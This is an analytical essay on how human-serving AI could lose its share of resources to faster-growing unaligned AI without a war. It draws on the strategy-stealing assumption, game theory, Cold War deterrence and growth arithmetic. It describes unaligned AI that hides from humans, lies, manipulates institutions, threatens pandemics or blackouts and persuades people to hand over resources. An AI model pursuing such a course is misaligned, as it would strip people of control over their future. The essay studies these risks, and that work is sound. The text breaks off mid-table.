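# How human-serving AI could lose its share of resources to faster-growing unaligned AI without a war

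## The strategy-stealing assumption and the argument from unequal growth

The *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy an AI outside human control uses to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans has a strategy that gains about as much. AI safety researchers use it to think about a future in which some powerful AI systems work for humans and others do not. If it holds, humans who start with most of the world's resources could expect to end with most of the influence over the future. The name comes from game theory, where one player in a symmetric game can often "steal" any good strategy the other player might have had.

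The assumption could fail suddenly, for example if an AI deliberately released a pandemic, or it could fail slowly. Suppose each side can hurt the other so badly that neither attacks, but AI systems outside human control grow slightly faster each year than those serving humans, because they have lower costs or take bigger risks. Humans' share of the total then shrinks, even though nobody has taken anything from them. This argument from unequal growth has several premises, and people who reject it often reject different ones.

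### The two sides and what they compete for

*Unaligned AI* here means AI that pursues goals humans did not choose and would not endorse. *Human-serving AI* means AI that acts on behalf of humans and keeps what it gains available for them to use. The "human side" means those humans and their AI.

The human side does not need human workers in order to keep up with unaligned AI. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what they value. Carlsmith expects human labour to be wildly uncompetitive in almost every job once AI technology matures. Human values could still remain competitive, because the AI doing the work could be as fast and as tough as any rival and then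 hand the proceeds to people.

The two sides compete for *flexible influence*, meaning resources or power whose use the holder can decide later. Money, energy and computing hardware mostly qualify, but a factory that can make only one thing is much less flexible. Humans need this flexibility because they have not yet worked out what they want from the far future, whereas an AI with a fixed and simple goal can commit its resources early.

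A side's *share* is its fraction of all the resources or flexible influence that both sides hold. Share matters over the very long run because the matter and energy within reach are finite. Once the two sides have claimed all of it, each can use only its fraction, whereas a firm in an ordinary economy can lose market share and still do very well. A side can also lose share while it grows. If the human side goes from 99 units to 198 while unaligned AI goes from 1 unit to 4, the humans have doubled what they own, but their share has fallen from 99% to about 98%.

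### Christiano's argument

The best-known form of the argument comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted a premise he could use to judge alignment schemes. He asked whether things will turn out tolerably if humans get AI that really works for them and start with most of the resources.

1. Humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%.
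2. The unaligned AI has some strategy, possibly a brilliant one, for turning its 1% into influence over the long-run future.
3. The humans divide into 99 groups with 1% of the resources each, so that every group is the same size as the AI.
4. By the strategy-stealing assumption, each group has a strategy that gains about as much flexible influence as the AI's strategy does.
5. There are now 100 contenders with equal prospects. Each can expect a hundredth of the total, and the 99 human groups together can expect 99%.

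The last step concerns expected shares, which are averages over possible outcomes. If the contest were winner-takes-all, humans would have a 99% chance of getting everything and a 1% chance of getting nothing, and that would count as a success under the argument. The argument divides humans into 99 groups only as a reasoning device. Real humans could stay together, and Christiano thinks they might then expect more than 99%, since a majority can act jointly to restrain a minority.

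The word "stealing" has caused some confusion. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected in the comments under the post that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that the human side's AI could neither observe nor understand. Christiano answered that he imagined the human-serving AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its plan, rather than watching its rival and copying it. Dai thought "strategy matching" would be a better name.

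Dai also saw a tension between an AI deferring to what its users want in the short term and planning as well as an unaligned rival. Christiano replied that a user's short-term wish can be as broad as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than as narrow as "start a car company". He said a capable AI can pursue the broad wish without knowing what its user will eventually choose. This seems right, but the argument assumes that humans have AI that plans as well as the unaligned AI, and that they can trust it with such a broad instruction.

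Dai also noticed that people, himself included, conflate the claim that humans can capture a proportional share of influence with the claim that the outcome will then be good. The second claim also requires humans to use their influence well. Everything below concerns the first claim.

### The symmetry theorem behind it

The step from equal size to equal prospects goes back to a mathematical result in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her setting, each of $n$ players picks an action. Player $i$ then receives a share $s_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which depends on everyone's actions and on $x$, a fact about the world that nobody knows. Shares are never negative and always add up to 1, which is what *unit-sum* means. The game is *symmetric* if the players' names make no difference, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares.

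Taylor proves that if a coalition contains at least $k/(k+1)$ of the players, for some whole number $k$, and knows everyone else's policy, it can secure at least $k/(k+1)$ of the shares in expectation. For example, with $k = 99$, such a coalition with 99% of the players can secure at least 99% of the shares in expectation.

Let $m$ be the number of remaining players, the rivals, and let $\pi$ be their policy, meaning their possibly random rule for choosing actions. The large coalition forms $k$ teams of $m$ players and lets any leftover players do as they like. Each team draws its actions independently from $\pi$, so the rivals and the $k$ teams are $k+1$ groups following the same policy. Because the game is symmetric, each group expects the same amount, $v$. The total is 1, so $(k+1)v \le 1$. The rivals therefore expect at most $1/(k+1)$, and the large coalition expects the rest.

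The large coalition can do this without knowing any more about $x$ than its rivals do. It also doesn't need to be better organised, because its teams act independently and each is only as big as the opposing coalition. Taylor raises this point herself, because a small group could probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and a plan that relied on secret coordination among 99% of the players would not be worth much.

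The theorem also guarantees nothing to a minority. Taylor constructs a game in which the players who chose the most popular action split everything. A majority coalition can pick an action at random and have all its members choose it, while the other players have to guess which one it is. With enough actions, the minority's expected share is close to zero. So the symmetry argument gives humans some reassurance only while they hold more than half of the resources.

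Even a majority coalition may get less than its proportional share when the numbers do not divide evenly. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour share the prize. Two rivals agree to pick one of each. If the other three all pick the same colour, the rival who picked the other colour takes everything. If they split two and one, the winning colour has one member from each camp, and they share the prize equally. The coalition of three therefore has 60% of the players but can get at most 50% of the prize, which is the share the theorem guarantees for $k = 1$. A commenter under Taylor's post pointed out that, for reasons like this, no stronger general guarantee is possible.

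The argument depends mainly on two conditions. The unit-sum condition fixes the players' total payoff, so no player can destroy or waste part of it, and wars and ruinous accidents are outside the model. Symmetry, the condition that unequal growth would break, means that a given amount of resources is worth as much in one player's hands as in another's.

Taylor's game also has only one round, after which the shares are settled. To apply the theorem to decades of economic growth, we have to assume that something like symmetry holds in every period. If it does, the human side's expected share at the end of each period equals its share at the start, so a 99% share stays at 99% in expectation. If the human side gets slightly less out of each unit of resources in every period, the shortfalls compound.

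Taylor raises a separate difficulty with copying. The best way to gather resources depends on where an agent is and what it has, so an "action" has to mean a method for turning one's own situation into a plan. She did not think it obvious how to infer such a method from another agent's behaviour. Christiano's answer to Dai partly addresses this, because an AI that can work out a plan for its own situation does not need to infer one from its rival. His answer does not help if the plan depends on avoiding burdens that only one side can avoid.

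### How good an approximation

Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to be useful, though not strictly true, and he devotes much of the post to eleven ways it might fail. For example, humans spend resources on staying alive, they refuse to do some things on principle, and an AI with less to lose may be more reckless.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted these failures into three groups. Some arise because influence is intrinsically easier to gather for some goals than for others. For example, it is easier to build an AI or an institution to pursue a goal when someone can check whether it succeeds. Others arise because the real world is not zero-sum, although Taylor's argument requires it to be, so a threat to destroy value can become a bargaining tool. The rest arise because humans care about more than long-run influence. In Taylor's terms, the threats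 violate the unit-sum condition, while most of the other failures violate symmetry because they give one side a better return on the same resources.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI built on the same principles as the brain, is more pessimistic. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first post in a series on that subject, he argues against counting on good artificial general intelligences (AGIs) to stop bad ones. He writes that there may be a period with no good AGIs. He also argues that out-of-control AGIs will have "asymmetric advantages" because they can steal, lie, manipulate institutions, and cause wars, pandemics, blackouts and famines, and because they do not have to reconcile many humans with different beliefs and aims.

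Most of the items on Byrnes's list are forms of attack. A credible threat of retaliation should discourage wars, pandemics and blackouts, as well as large-scale theft, which is a form of seizure. If deterrence works, an unaligned AI keeps two of the advantages Byrnes lists. It can still lie and manipulate below the level that would provoke a response, and it isn't slowed by human disagreement. Both could plausibly help it grow faster for a long time. Byrnes's case against strategy-stealing is therefore strongest where there is no deterrence, though he also supplies the beginnings of a different argument, about faster growth, that applies when deterrence works.

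### The argument from unequal growth

The argument from unequal growth begins with a *stable standoff*, in which each side can retaliate so heavily that neither gains by attacking. The next step is the *growth gap*, which is the unaligned side's growth rate minus the human-serving side's. The argument ends with *share drift*, a change in each side's share of resources that comes from unequal growth rather than from seizure or destruction.

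1. Neither side can profitably attack the other.
2. Deterrence does not equalise growth.
3. The unaligned side has growth advantages that the human side cannot copy or will not copy.
4. These advantages recur.
5. Nothing else restores the shares.

Therefore the human side's share falls.

Both pessimists and optimists may reject the first premise. A pessimist may think that unaligned AI would find a decisive first strike, so humans would lose long before slow growth mattered. An optimist may think that a side with 99% of the resources could disarm a side with 1%. If either is right, the argument is irrelevant, but neither objection is a flaw in its reasoning. The premise could also hold without any threats if conditions are *defence-dominant*, meaning that holding a resource takes much less effort than seizing it.

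Premise 2 is that the threat of retaliation deters attacks but not growth. A side that fears a devastating reply will not bomb its rival's power stations, but it can still build more of its own. The natural objection is that threats can deter growth too, since one side might announce that it will treat the other's expansion past some point as an attack. Finnveden's remark about threats is relevant here, because a side that can credibly threaten to destroy value may extract concessions, and it is hard to say in advance which side would gain more.

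Premise 3 concerns the *alignment tax*, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making an AI aligned, compared with an equally capable unaligned one. Carlsmith divides this tax into two parts. The first comes from the difficulty of pointing an AI at the intended values, and better technique might bring it close to zero. The second comes from the content of the values. People who refuse to do certain things, whatever the benefit, are at a disadvantage even if their AI understands them perfectly. Unaligned AI therefore has one advantage that humans cannot copy yet and another that they could copy but choose not to. Someone who attacks premise 3 has to argue that both parts of the tax are negligible, or that unaligned AI has comparable disadvantages.

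One can accept all of that and still reject premise 4. A *one-off cost* lowers a side's resources once without changing its later growth rate, whereas a *recurring cost* lowers the growth rate for as long as it lasts. If aligning an AI takes an extra year of work and the resulting system is then as productive as any other, the human side takes a single loss and its share settles at a somewhat lower level. Christiano relies on this distinction when he discusses people who care less about the far future than an unaligned AI does. He thinks this difference may give the AI a one-time advantage but doesn't change the basic dynamics. Dai doubted that the advantage would be one-time, and added that even a one-time advantage could deprive humans of much of what the universe might have offered. So if premise 4 is false, the human share would not keep shrinking, but the loss could still be large.

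Premise 5 is the broadest and faces the most varied objections. The larger side may grow faster because it is larger. The faster side's discoveries may reach the slower side through *diffusion*, the spread of technology from the side that invented it to others by trade, copying or theft. The human side may find a way to hold its rival back without attacking it. Defending the premise requires showing that such forces combined are weaker than the growth gap.

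The conclusion is only that the human side's share falls, not that it falls far. If the growth gap is tiny, the share might drop from 99% to 98% by the time the two sides run out of new resources to claim, and few people would call that a catastrophe. Someone could accept all five premises and still think the problem minor, so a separate argument is needed about how large the gap is and how long it lasts.

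### Share drift and mutual waste

Share drift is different from competition that makes everybody worse off, though Carlsmith thinks people too often conflate the two. He uses "negative-sum dynamics" for competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would. In an arms race, for example, both countries would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere, but each builds because the other does. He treats failures of the strategy-stealing assumption as a separate category, in which competition puts good values at a disadvantage even when nothing is wasted.

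Competition can waste a lot of resources without changing each side's share. In a simple contest, two sides own 100 units each and compete for another 200, which are divided in proportion to what each spends on the race. Given what the other spends, each side does best by spending 50, so each ends up with 150, the 50 it kept plus the 100 it won. If they had agreed to split the new resources evenly without racing, each would have had 200. The race wastes a quarter of the total resources, but each side's share is still 50%.

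The remedies differ as well. Carlsmith's remedy for negative-sum competition is coordination. This is hard, but no one in an arms race wants the waste, and better technology may make binding commitments easier. In this sense he considers negative-sum competition the easier problem. He illustrates with a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Like humans, it would benefit from having resources left at the end, so it too has a reason to agree to a slower and less wasteful race.

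Carlsmith's example of the harder problem is an agent with a "locust-like" value system, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn all of it to arrive at the next one 1% faster. Humans who wanted the galaxy for something would never do this, and neither would the paperclip maximiser. The human side can't steal this strategy without giving up what it wanted the resources for. It also can't bargain the problem away, as it could with the paperclip maximiser, because the locust loses nothing it values by burning the galaxy.

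Unaligned AI could gain share without being anything like a locust, simply by saving steadily on costs that the human side still bears. But an agreement would face a similar obstacle. Shares add up to one, so any share the human side keeps by slowing its rival is share the rival gives up. An unaligned AI that is growing faster has no reason to surrender its advantage unless the human side can offer it something in return or threaten it. In a stable standoff, the human side can threaten very large retaliation for an attack, but outgrowing a rival is not obviously an attack.

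## What mutual deterrence protects and what it leaves open

Deterrence by retaliation works when an attacker expects to lose more than it would gain. Each side leaves the other's cities, factories or data centres alone but keeps the means to destroy them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other's people and industry with nuclear weapons. A standoff between human-serving and unaligned AI would need equivalent threats. Unaligned AI could threaten people directly, perhaps with engineered diseases or attacks on food and power supplies. The human side would have to threaten something the AI values, such as its hardware, its energy supply or the resources it plans to use later. That could be difficult if the AI has hidden copies of itself.

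### How the threat of retaliation works

Suppose one side expects to gain $G$ by attacking first, and its rival would retaliate with probability $p$, doing damage $D_2$. Compared with the status quo, the expected value of attacking is $G - pD_2$, so the attacker should expect a net loss whenever $pD_2$ is larger than $G$. Deterrence can therefore fail because the retaliation would be too weak or because the attacker doesn't expect it.

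How strongly a country can retaliate depends on what survives the attack. In 1941 the United States kept B-17 bombers in the Philippines, hoping that they would make Japan hesitate. The bombers were lined up for take-off, which made them an easy target, and Japan struck them first. The lecture course Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) uses this case to show that a threat to retaliate is not very credible if the enemy can destroy the retaliatory force. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on the force a country would have left after a surprise attack, which may be much smaller than the force it owns.

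A country could also try to protect its cities and industry, but in the nuclear case the attacker had the advantage. Glenn Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* describes a study he led as an Air Force general of every way to limit the damage from a Soviet attack, from missile defences to fallout shelters. Its main conclusion was that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack that cost less. James Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, cites Pentagon studies from the period, which found that for each extra dollar the Soviets spent on attack forces, the United States would have had to spend $2 to protect 60% of its industry, or $3 to protect 70%. The nuclear standoff was thus offence-dominant, and it rested on each side's ability to retaliate.

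The probability $p$ depends mostly on the victim's will to retaliate. Retaliation does not bring back what the victim lost, and it may provoke a second attack, so an enemy might doubt that the victim would do it. The doubt is smaller after an enormous attack, because people who have lost most of what they value have little reason to hold back. It is much larger after a minor provocation, and this matters a great deal for premise 2.

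Fear can also start a war that neither side wants. Suppose one side believes with probability $q$ that its rival is about to attack, and that such an attack would do damage $D_1$. The expected damage from waiting is then $qD_1$. Striking first is worth $G - pD_2$, where $D_2$ is the damage the rival could still do afterward. Let $G = 10$, $D_1 = 100$ and $p = 0.9$. If the rival's forces are so vulnerable that $D_2 = 20$, striking is worth $10 - 18 = -8$, so it beats waiting if $q$ exceeds 8%. If most of the rival's forces would survive, so that $D_2 = 90$, striking is worth $-71$ and beats waiting only if $q$ exceeds 71%. This is why the economist Thomas Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, valued forces that can survive an attack. They reduce the danger of deliberate aggression and of wars that begin with an accident or a false alarm.

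### The objection that one side could win outright

Some commenters under Christiano's essay doubt that such a standoff would ever form. One compared it to a gunfight, where learning that the winning strategy is to shoot first is useless once the other man has fired. The same commenter thought that a hostile AI, or a group of people using one, would probably win with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources because current technology favours attackers so heavily.

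Another commenter replied that humans could plan to destroy the AI first instead of waiting and copying it. The critic accepted the logic but answered that people can't attack an enemy they don't know about. An AI with 1% of the world's resources would probably begin by hiding from the people who control the other 99%.

Christiano's arithmetic covers a contest that one contender wins outright only if the contenders are equal. Human groups would not be equal contenders in a war of elimination. They would not know whom to strike, and most of them would refuse to kill nearly everyone else to win. A small AI can also hide in a way that people who own almost everything cannot. The war would also destroy much of what the contenders were fighting over, so the unit-sum condition would fail too.

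The critic wanted Christiano to say at the start that his argument covers only futures in which neither side can eliminate the other. The other commenter thought the essay already covered these dangers in its list of ways the assumption might fail. They disagree partly about presentation, but the critic's restriction is correct, and it also applies to the argument from unequal growth.

Premise 1 requires destruction to take so few resources that a side with 1% of the total can do unacceptable harm to a side with 99%. It also requires that neither side be able to disarm the other. Nuclear missiles on submarines come close to meeting both conditions, since one submarine can destroy many cities and an enemy can't count on finding every submarine. Nobody knows whether advanced AI would preserve this combination. The 0.25% figure is a guess, but the critic is right that being able to destroy a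 lot with few resources helps a first strike as much as a deterrent.

Hiding and deterring also conflict to some extent, because an AI that wants to deter humans has to let them know that it exists and can hurt them. A stable standoff could therefore begin only after the AI had given up or lost its secrecy, and the period before that might be the most dangerous.

### Peace, secure holdings and constant shares

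If a standoff forms, it could keep both sides from attacking and protect what each already owns from seizure, but it wouldn't necessarily keep their shares of resources constant. Imagine that the human side owns 99 factories and unaligned AI owns one. Over thirty years, nobody destroys or takes a factory, but the AI builds 32 more while the human side only maintains its own. The human share falls from 99% to 75%, even though the human side still has all 99 of its original factories.

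Even without a war, property may not be secure. A side that would answer an invasion with devastating force might do nothing about a stolen design or a hacked bank account, and small thefts add up. Some people expect AI systems to respect human property because the AIs would own property themselves and would want protection from one another. This could work if the AIs distrust each other, but if they trust each other enough, they could agree to take humans' property and divide it among themselves.

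Even perfect protection of existing property would leave open most of the ways one side can gain on another. Either side can build new power stations and computing hardware on land it already owns, or invent ways to get more out of the same materials. A side that reinvests half of its income will also usually outgrow one that reinvests a quarter. These activities take nothing from the rival, and in an ordinary economy people would welcome them.

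Threatening to retaliate against theft also doesn't stop people from giving up resources voluntarily. Humans might sell land, mines or companies to unaligned AI and spend the money on things they enjoy now. Each sale may be a good bargain for the seller, but the human side as a whole loses flexible influence. An AI might also persuade people to hand over resources or political authority. In his exchange with Dai, Christiano worried that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

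Unowned resources may matter most in the long run. Nearly all the matter and energy beyond Earth belongs to nobody, so a rule that protects existing holdings does not determine who gets it. If each side keeps whatever it reaches first, the faster side can claim most of these resources without breaking the rule, and the initial 99% would be a share of Earth's resources only.

A threat to retaliate against a rival's faster growth is hard to believe. In any one year, the threatening side might lose a fraction of a percentage point of share to that growth, but it could lose nearly everything by carrying out the threat. The rival would also have no single act to avoid, since growth consists of thousands of ordinary investments. A side might still find limited threats or bargains that work, but the usual kind of deterrence does not provide them. Premise 2 therefore seems sound as a claim about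 what retaliation deters by default.

Premises 1 and 2 are not fully independent, however, because unequal growth could eventually undermine the standoff. Milne (2017) asks whether nuclear-armed rivals regard their mutual vulnerability as inescapable. They can accept it and maintain forces that would survive an attack, but a state that grows much richer than its rival may hope to escape it. By the Pentagon's figures, protecting 70% of industry required three dollars of defence for every extra dollar the attacker spent. A side with the same resources as its rival could not sustain that spending, but one with three-quarters of the combined resources perhaps could. The side that is losing share could therefore eventually suffer a sudden defeat.

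### The United States and the Soviet Union

The Cold War is the best historical case of two rivals that could destroy each other and kept competing economically, but it fits the model fully only in its later decades. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance during the Cold War*, a teaching handout, dates mutual deterrence from 1968. It divides the earlier years into an American nuclear monopoly until 1952, a "delicate balance" from 1953 to 1961 and then several years of American superiority.

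American leaders did worry that they might lose the Cold War because the Soviet economy was outgrowing theirs. In the late 1950s it seemed to be growing much faster, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev predicted that it would overtake the United States in output per person by about 1970. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2014) describes how seriously Washington took this. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, called Soviet growth the most serious challenge the country had ever faced in peacetime. John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election, putting Soviet output at 44% of America's and warning of the day when it would reach 60% or 90%.

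The United States responded mainly by trying to grow faster. According to Trachtenberg, annual growth rose from 2.8% in President Eisenhower's second term to 5.7% in the four years after Kennedy took office, partly because of modestly expansionary policies. Soviet growth meanwhile slowed, and by 1964 the CIA was briefing reporters and allied governments on the slowdown.

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated the output of both countries in 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for differences in prices between countries and over time. The ratios and shares in the table are calculated from his estimates.

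| Year | Soviet output (billions) | US output (billions) | Soviet output as a percentage of US output | Soviet share of the two-country total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 510 | 1,456 | 35% | 26% |
| 1973 | 1,513 | 3,537 | 43% | 30% |
| 1989 | 2,037 | 5,704 | 36% | 26% |

From 1950 to 1973 the Soviet economy grew by about 4.8% a year and the American economy by about 3.9%. From 1973 to 1989 the rates were about 1.9% and 3.0%. The Soviet share of the two countries' combined output rose by four percentage points and then fell by the same amount, though neither country had attacked the other or taken its territory. This supports premise 2, since deterrence did not hold the shares constant. The Soviet growth advantage also lasted more than twenty years before it reversed, which makes it harder to justify projecting a growth gap far into the future.

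CIA estimates show a similar rise and fall at a higher level. In a 1970 estimate, Soviet output rose from about 48% of America's in 1961 to 51% in 1969. In a later series, it fell from 58% in 1975 to 55% by the early 1980s. But the CIA found almost no change in the ratio between the two alliances. The United States and its allies produced about three times as much as the Soviet bloc in 1960, 1970 and 1980.

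These numbers have been controversial since the Soviet Union fell. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan claimed that the CIA had thought the Soviet economy was about three times its real size. Trachtenberg thinks the CIA may well have overestimated Soviet output, but he considers the evidence for such a large error weak, partly because a country that poor could not have built the Soviet armed forces. Maddison (1998), in *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy*, also defended the CIA's work, particularly its growth estimates, so his agreement with the CIA on the trend is not strong independent confirmation. Others think the usual figures are too low. Ball, in *Does socialism really lead to economic failure*, argues that earlier versions of Maddison's database gave a negative view of the communist economies' record.

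Part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same production data. Economists have to choose a set of prices to add up tractors, bread and haircuts. Soviet output usually looks larger relative to American output when both are valued in American prices than in Soviet ones. The CIA averaged the two results. The World Bank economist Yuri Dikhanov argues that the choice of prices can affect the comparison considerably more than errors in the underlying data.

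An error in the level of Soviet output matters less here than an error in its growth. If true output was a third of the estimate in every year, the Soviet Union was much weaker than people thought, but the ratio still rose and fell at the same times. If Maddison's figures overstate Soviet growth by one percentage point a year from 1950, the ratio fell from 35% to about 24% instead of ending where it began. An error of this size is quite possible, since between 1967 and 1990 the CIA lowered its estimate of Soviet growth in the early 1950s from 6.8% to 4.9% a year.

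### How much unequal growth explains

On Maddison's figures, loss of share does not explain the Soviet collapse well, because the Soviet Union had about the same share of combined Soviet and American output in 1989 as in 1950. Its low share was a burden throughout, since with an economy 36% as large as America's, it had to spend about 14% of its output to match what 5% of American output would buy. Noren reports CIA estimates that defence took 14% to 16% of Soviet output from 1960 to 1990. But he also reports that the figure was 24% in 1951, when the economy was growing quickly, so it is hard to blame the later slowdown on defence alone.

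Slow growth mattered in a less direct way. By the CIA's 1990 estimates, Soviet growth fell from 5.5% a year in the late 1950s to 1.8% in the early 1980s. Noren attributes the slowdown fundamentally to declining efficiency in the use of labour and capital, and thinks it finally pushed Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, into economic reform. The reforms weakened central planning before markets could replace it. Gorbachev also allowed much freer speech, which let people express discontent they had kept to themselves. In 1991 the Soviet republics refused to support the central budget, and the breakup of the country damaged the economy further.

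Noren also cites bad luck, including the fall in energy prices after 1985, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and several years of poor weather for farming. CIA analysts had foreseen the slow growth but not its consequences. In July 1984 they expected growth of 2% a year or less, but thought this was unlikely to bring widespread unrest or significant liberalisation by 1990. Unequal growth seems to have been one reason Soviet leaders attempted risky reforms, but the results of those reforms depended largely on internal politics.

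The comparison with AI is also imperfect because the two superpowers were never the only contenders. By Maddison's figures, they together produced 37% of world output in 1950 and 29% in 1989. Japan had no nuclear weapons, but its economy grew almost fourteenfold over that period and ended up larger than the Soviet Union's. This illustrates how little a nuclear arsenal does to protect a country's economic rank, though Japan also had American protection and access to foreign markets. A contest between human-serving and unaligned AI might have no third parties of comparable size.

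The largest difference is that both superpowers were human societies. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russians and Ukrainians still lived on its land and worked in its factories, and they could adopt whatever institutions they thought had worked better elsewhere. A loss of share that was tolerable between two countries could be permanent and much more serious if the resources went to unaligned AI that was indifferent to human welfare.

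## How fast unequal growth changes shares

Between 1950 and 1973, the Soviet economy grew faster than the American one, but its share of their combined output rose by only four percentage points. Neither economy doubled even twice in that time. In a contest between human-serving and unaligned AI, resources might double dozens of times, and over that much growth even a small difference in rates can leave the faster-growing side with nearly everything.

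### The share formula

Suppose the human side starts with resources $H_0$ and grows at a constant rate $h$, while unaligned AI starts with $U_0$ and grows at a constant rate $u$. After $t$ years they have $H_0e^{ht}$ and $U_0e^{ut}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of human to unaligned resources:

$$R(t) = R_0\,e^{-gt}$$

Here $R_0 = H_0/U_0$ is the starting ratio and $g = u - h$ is the growth gap. The human share is $R/(1+R)$, so a ratio of 99 means a share of 99% and a ratio of 1 means 50%. The growth rates are continuous, which makes them a little lower than the usual annual figures. For example, an economy that grows 30% over a year has a continuous growth rate of about 26%.

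The two sides are equal when $R(t) = 1$, at $t = \ln(R_0)/g$. If humans start with 99% of resources, $\ln(R_0) = \ln(99)$ is about 4.6, so the two sides become equal after about 460 years with a gap of 1 percentage point a year, 92 years with a gap of 5 points and 18 years with a gap of 26 points. A 26-point gap would arise if unaligned AI grew by 30% a year and the human side did not grow at all, since $\ln(1.3) \approx 0.26$.

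The human share falls slowly at first. With a gap of 1 percentage point, humans have 97% after one century, 93% after two, 83% after three and 1% after about 920 years. The yearly loss equals $g$ times the human share times the unaligned share, which is 0.01 percentage points in the first year and 0.25 at parity. People who watched only their own share could easily think for a century that little was happening. The unaligned share would be more informative, because it would double in the first 70 years.

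Parity depends less on the starting share than on the growth gap. If humans began with 99.9% of resources instead of 99%, their proportional lead would be about ten times as large, but with a growth gap of 1 percentage point a year, parity would come only 230 years later. Halving the gap instead would delay parity by 460 years. A mistake about the starting share therefore matters much less than a mistake about the gap.

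The formula is only arithmetic, so its projections are no more reliable than the assumption that both growth rates stay constant. On Maddison's figures, the Soviet economy grew faster than the US economy from 1950 to 1973 and would have caught up around 2070 if both rates had held, but after 1973 it grew more slowly. The formula also leaves out the possibility that growth speeds up with size, which would favour the larger side.

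### One-off and recurring costs

In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, the alignment researcher Mark Xu describes two ways for an investor with 100 dollars to lose out. She might lose 50 dollars to a Ponzi scheme, which leaves her with the other 50. Or she might give the 50 dollars to a competing firm that triples its money every year while she only doubles hers. Xu points out that the faster firm will eventually have almost all the wealth. At these rates, after ten years the investor has 51,200 dollars, about a thousand times what she had left, but the competitor has nearly 3 million dollars and her share has fallen from 50% to 1.7%.

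The Ponzi scheme causes a one-off loss. If the human side starts with 99 units of resources and the AI with 1, losing 20% once leaves the human side with 79.2 units and lowers its share from 99% to 98.75%. Losing half would leave it with a 98% share, and losing nine-tenths would leave it with 91%. If the two sides grow at the same rate afterwards, the share stays at its new level.

A lost share doesn't recover. The economist Philip Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), reach the same conclusion about inequality between people once machines can do all the work. If everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, inequality would stabilise at some high level. A family that squandered its fortune could essentially never regain its place, because nobody could catch up by working.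 If some people persistently saved more than others, they would keep pulling further ahead.

A recurring handicap has this second effect. If growth never ends, any gap $g$ above zero eventually gives the faster side nearly everything, because $e^{-gt}$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. With a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point, this takes tens of thousands of years. It happens because growth compounds. If each side instead added a fixed yearly amount proportional to its starting resources, a permanent 20% handicap would never push the human share below 98.75%.

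In practice, a one-off loss and a gap in growth rates can turn into each other. A gap of 5 percentage points a year that closes after ten years has the same effect as losing 39% of one's resources once, and leaves the human side with 98.4% of the total. A 20% loss that recurs with every new generation of AI brings the two sides level by the 21st generation. A delay is also a one-off loss, but its size depends on how fast the rival is growing. Waiting a year to make an AI safe is equivalent to losing about 3% of one's resources if the rival grows by 3% in that year, and half of them if the rival doubles.

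A yearly expense doesn't always lower the human side's growth rate. Suppose the human side spends 10% of its output on checking its AI's work. If growth comes mainly from new technology that both sides can use, the human economy will be about 10% smaller than it would have been, but it can grow just as fast, and its share settles at 98.9%. If growth comes from machines building more machines, the human side grows more slowly because it can't reinvest that 10%. With a 30% return and everything else reinvested, it grows at 27% while its rival grows at 30%, and the two become equal in size after about 150 years.

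Trammell and Patel make this distinction when they discuss taxes on capital. Today a lower saving rate does not permanently lower growth, because there are soon too few workers to operate extra machines, and growth depends on labour-saving inventions. Under full automation there is no shortage of workers, so a lower saving rate means lower growth. Full automation could therefore turn some costs that are now effectively one-off into recurring ones, which would put the human side at a disadvantage if it has more such costs than its rival.

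Christiano's claim that an AI which cares more about the far future would gain only a one-time advantage depends on the same question. In his example, the AI spends all its resources on influencing the future while humans spend only a tenth of theirs, and he says it wouldn't be surprising if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. That figure is about right if humans set aside a tenth of what they own at the start and never touch it. Out of 100 units of resources, humans would then have 9.9 devoted to the future and the AI would have 1, which gives the AI 9% of the influence.

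But if both sides earn 10% a year on everything they own and the humans consume nine-tenths of their income, the humans' wealth grows at 1% a year while the AI's grows at 10%, and the humans lose their majority in about 51 years. Dai's doubt that the advantage would be one-time therefore seems justified unless something stops people from spending the part they set aside. One way to limit that spending would be trusts that keep heirs from spending their inheritance quickly, which Trammell and Patel expect wealthy families to use more.

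### Counting doublings

Nobody knows how fast an economy run by AI would grow, so it is easier to measure growth in doublings than in years. Suppose the unaligned side doubles its resources $N$ times before growth ends, and the human side completes a fraction $f$ fewer doublings. Each doubling the human side misses halves the ratio of its resources to the unaligned side's, so a ratio that starts at $R_0$ ends at $R_0 \times 2^{-fN}$.

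In these examples, the human side starts with 99% of all resources and the unaligned side with 1%. The unaligned side doubles its resources 40 times, which multiplies them by about a trillion. If the human side completes 1% fewer doublings, it falls 0.4 of a doubling behind and ends with 98.7% of the total. With 10% fewer, it falls four doublings behind and ends with 86%. With 25% fewer, it falls ten behind and ends with 9%. The table gives the final human share for other amounts of growth from the same starting point.

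| Doublings by the unaligned side | Human side completes 1% fewer | 10% fewer | 25% fewer |
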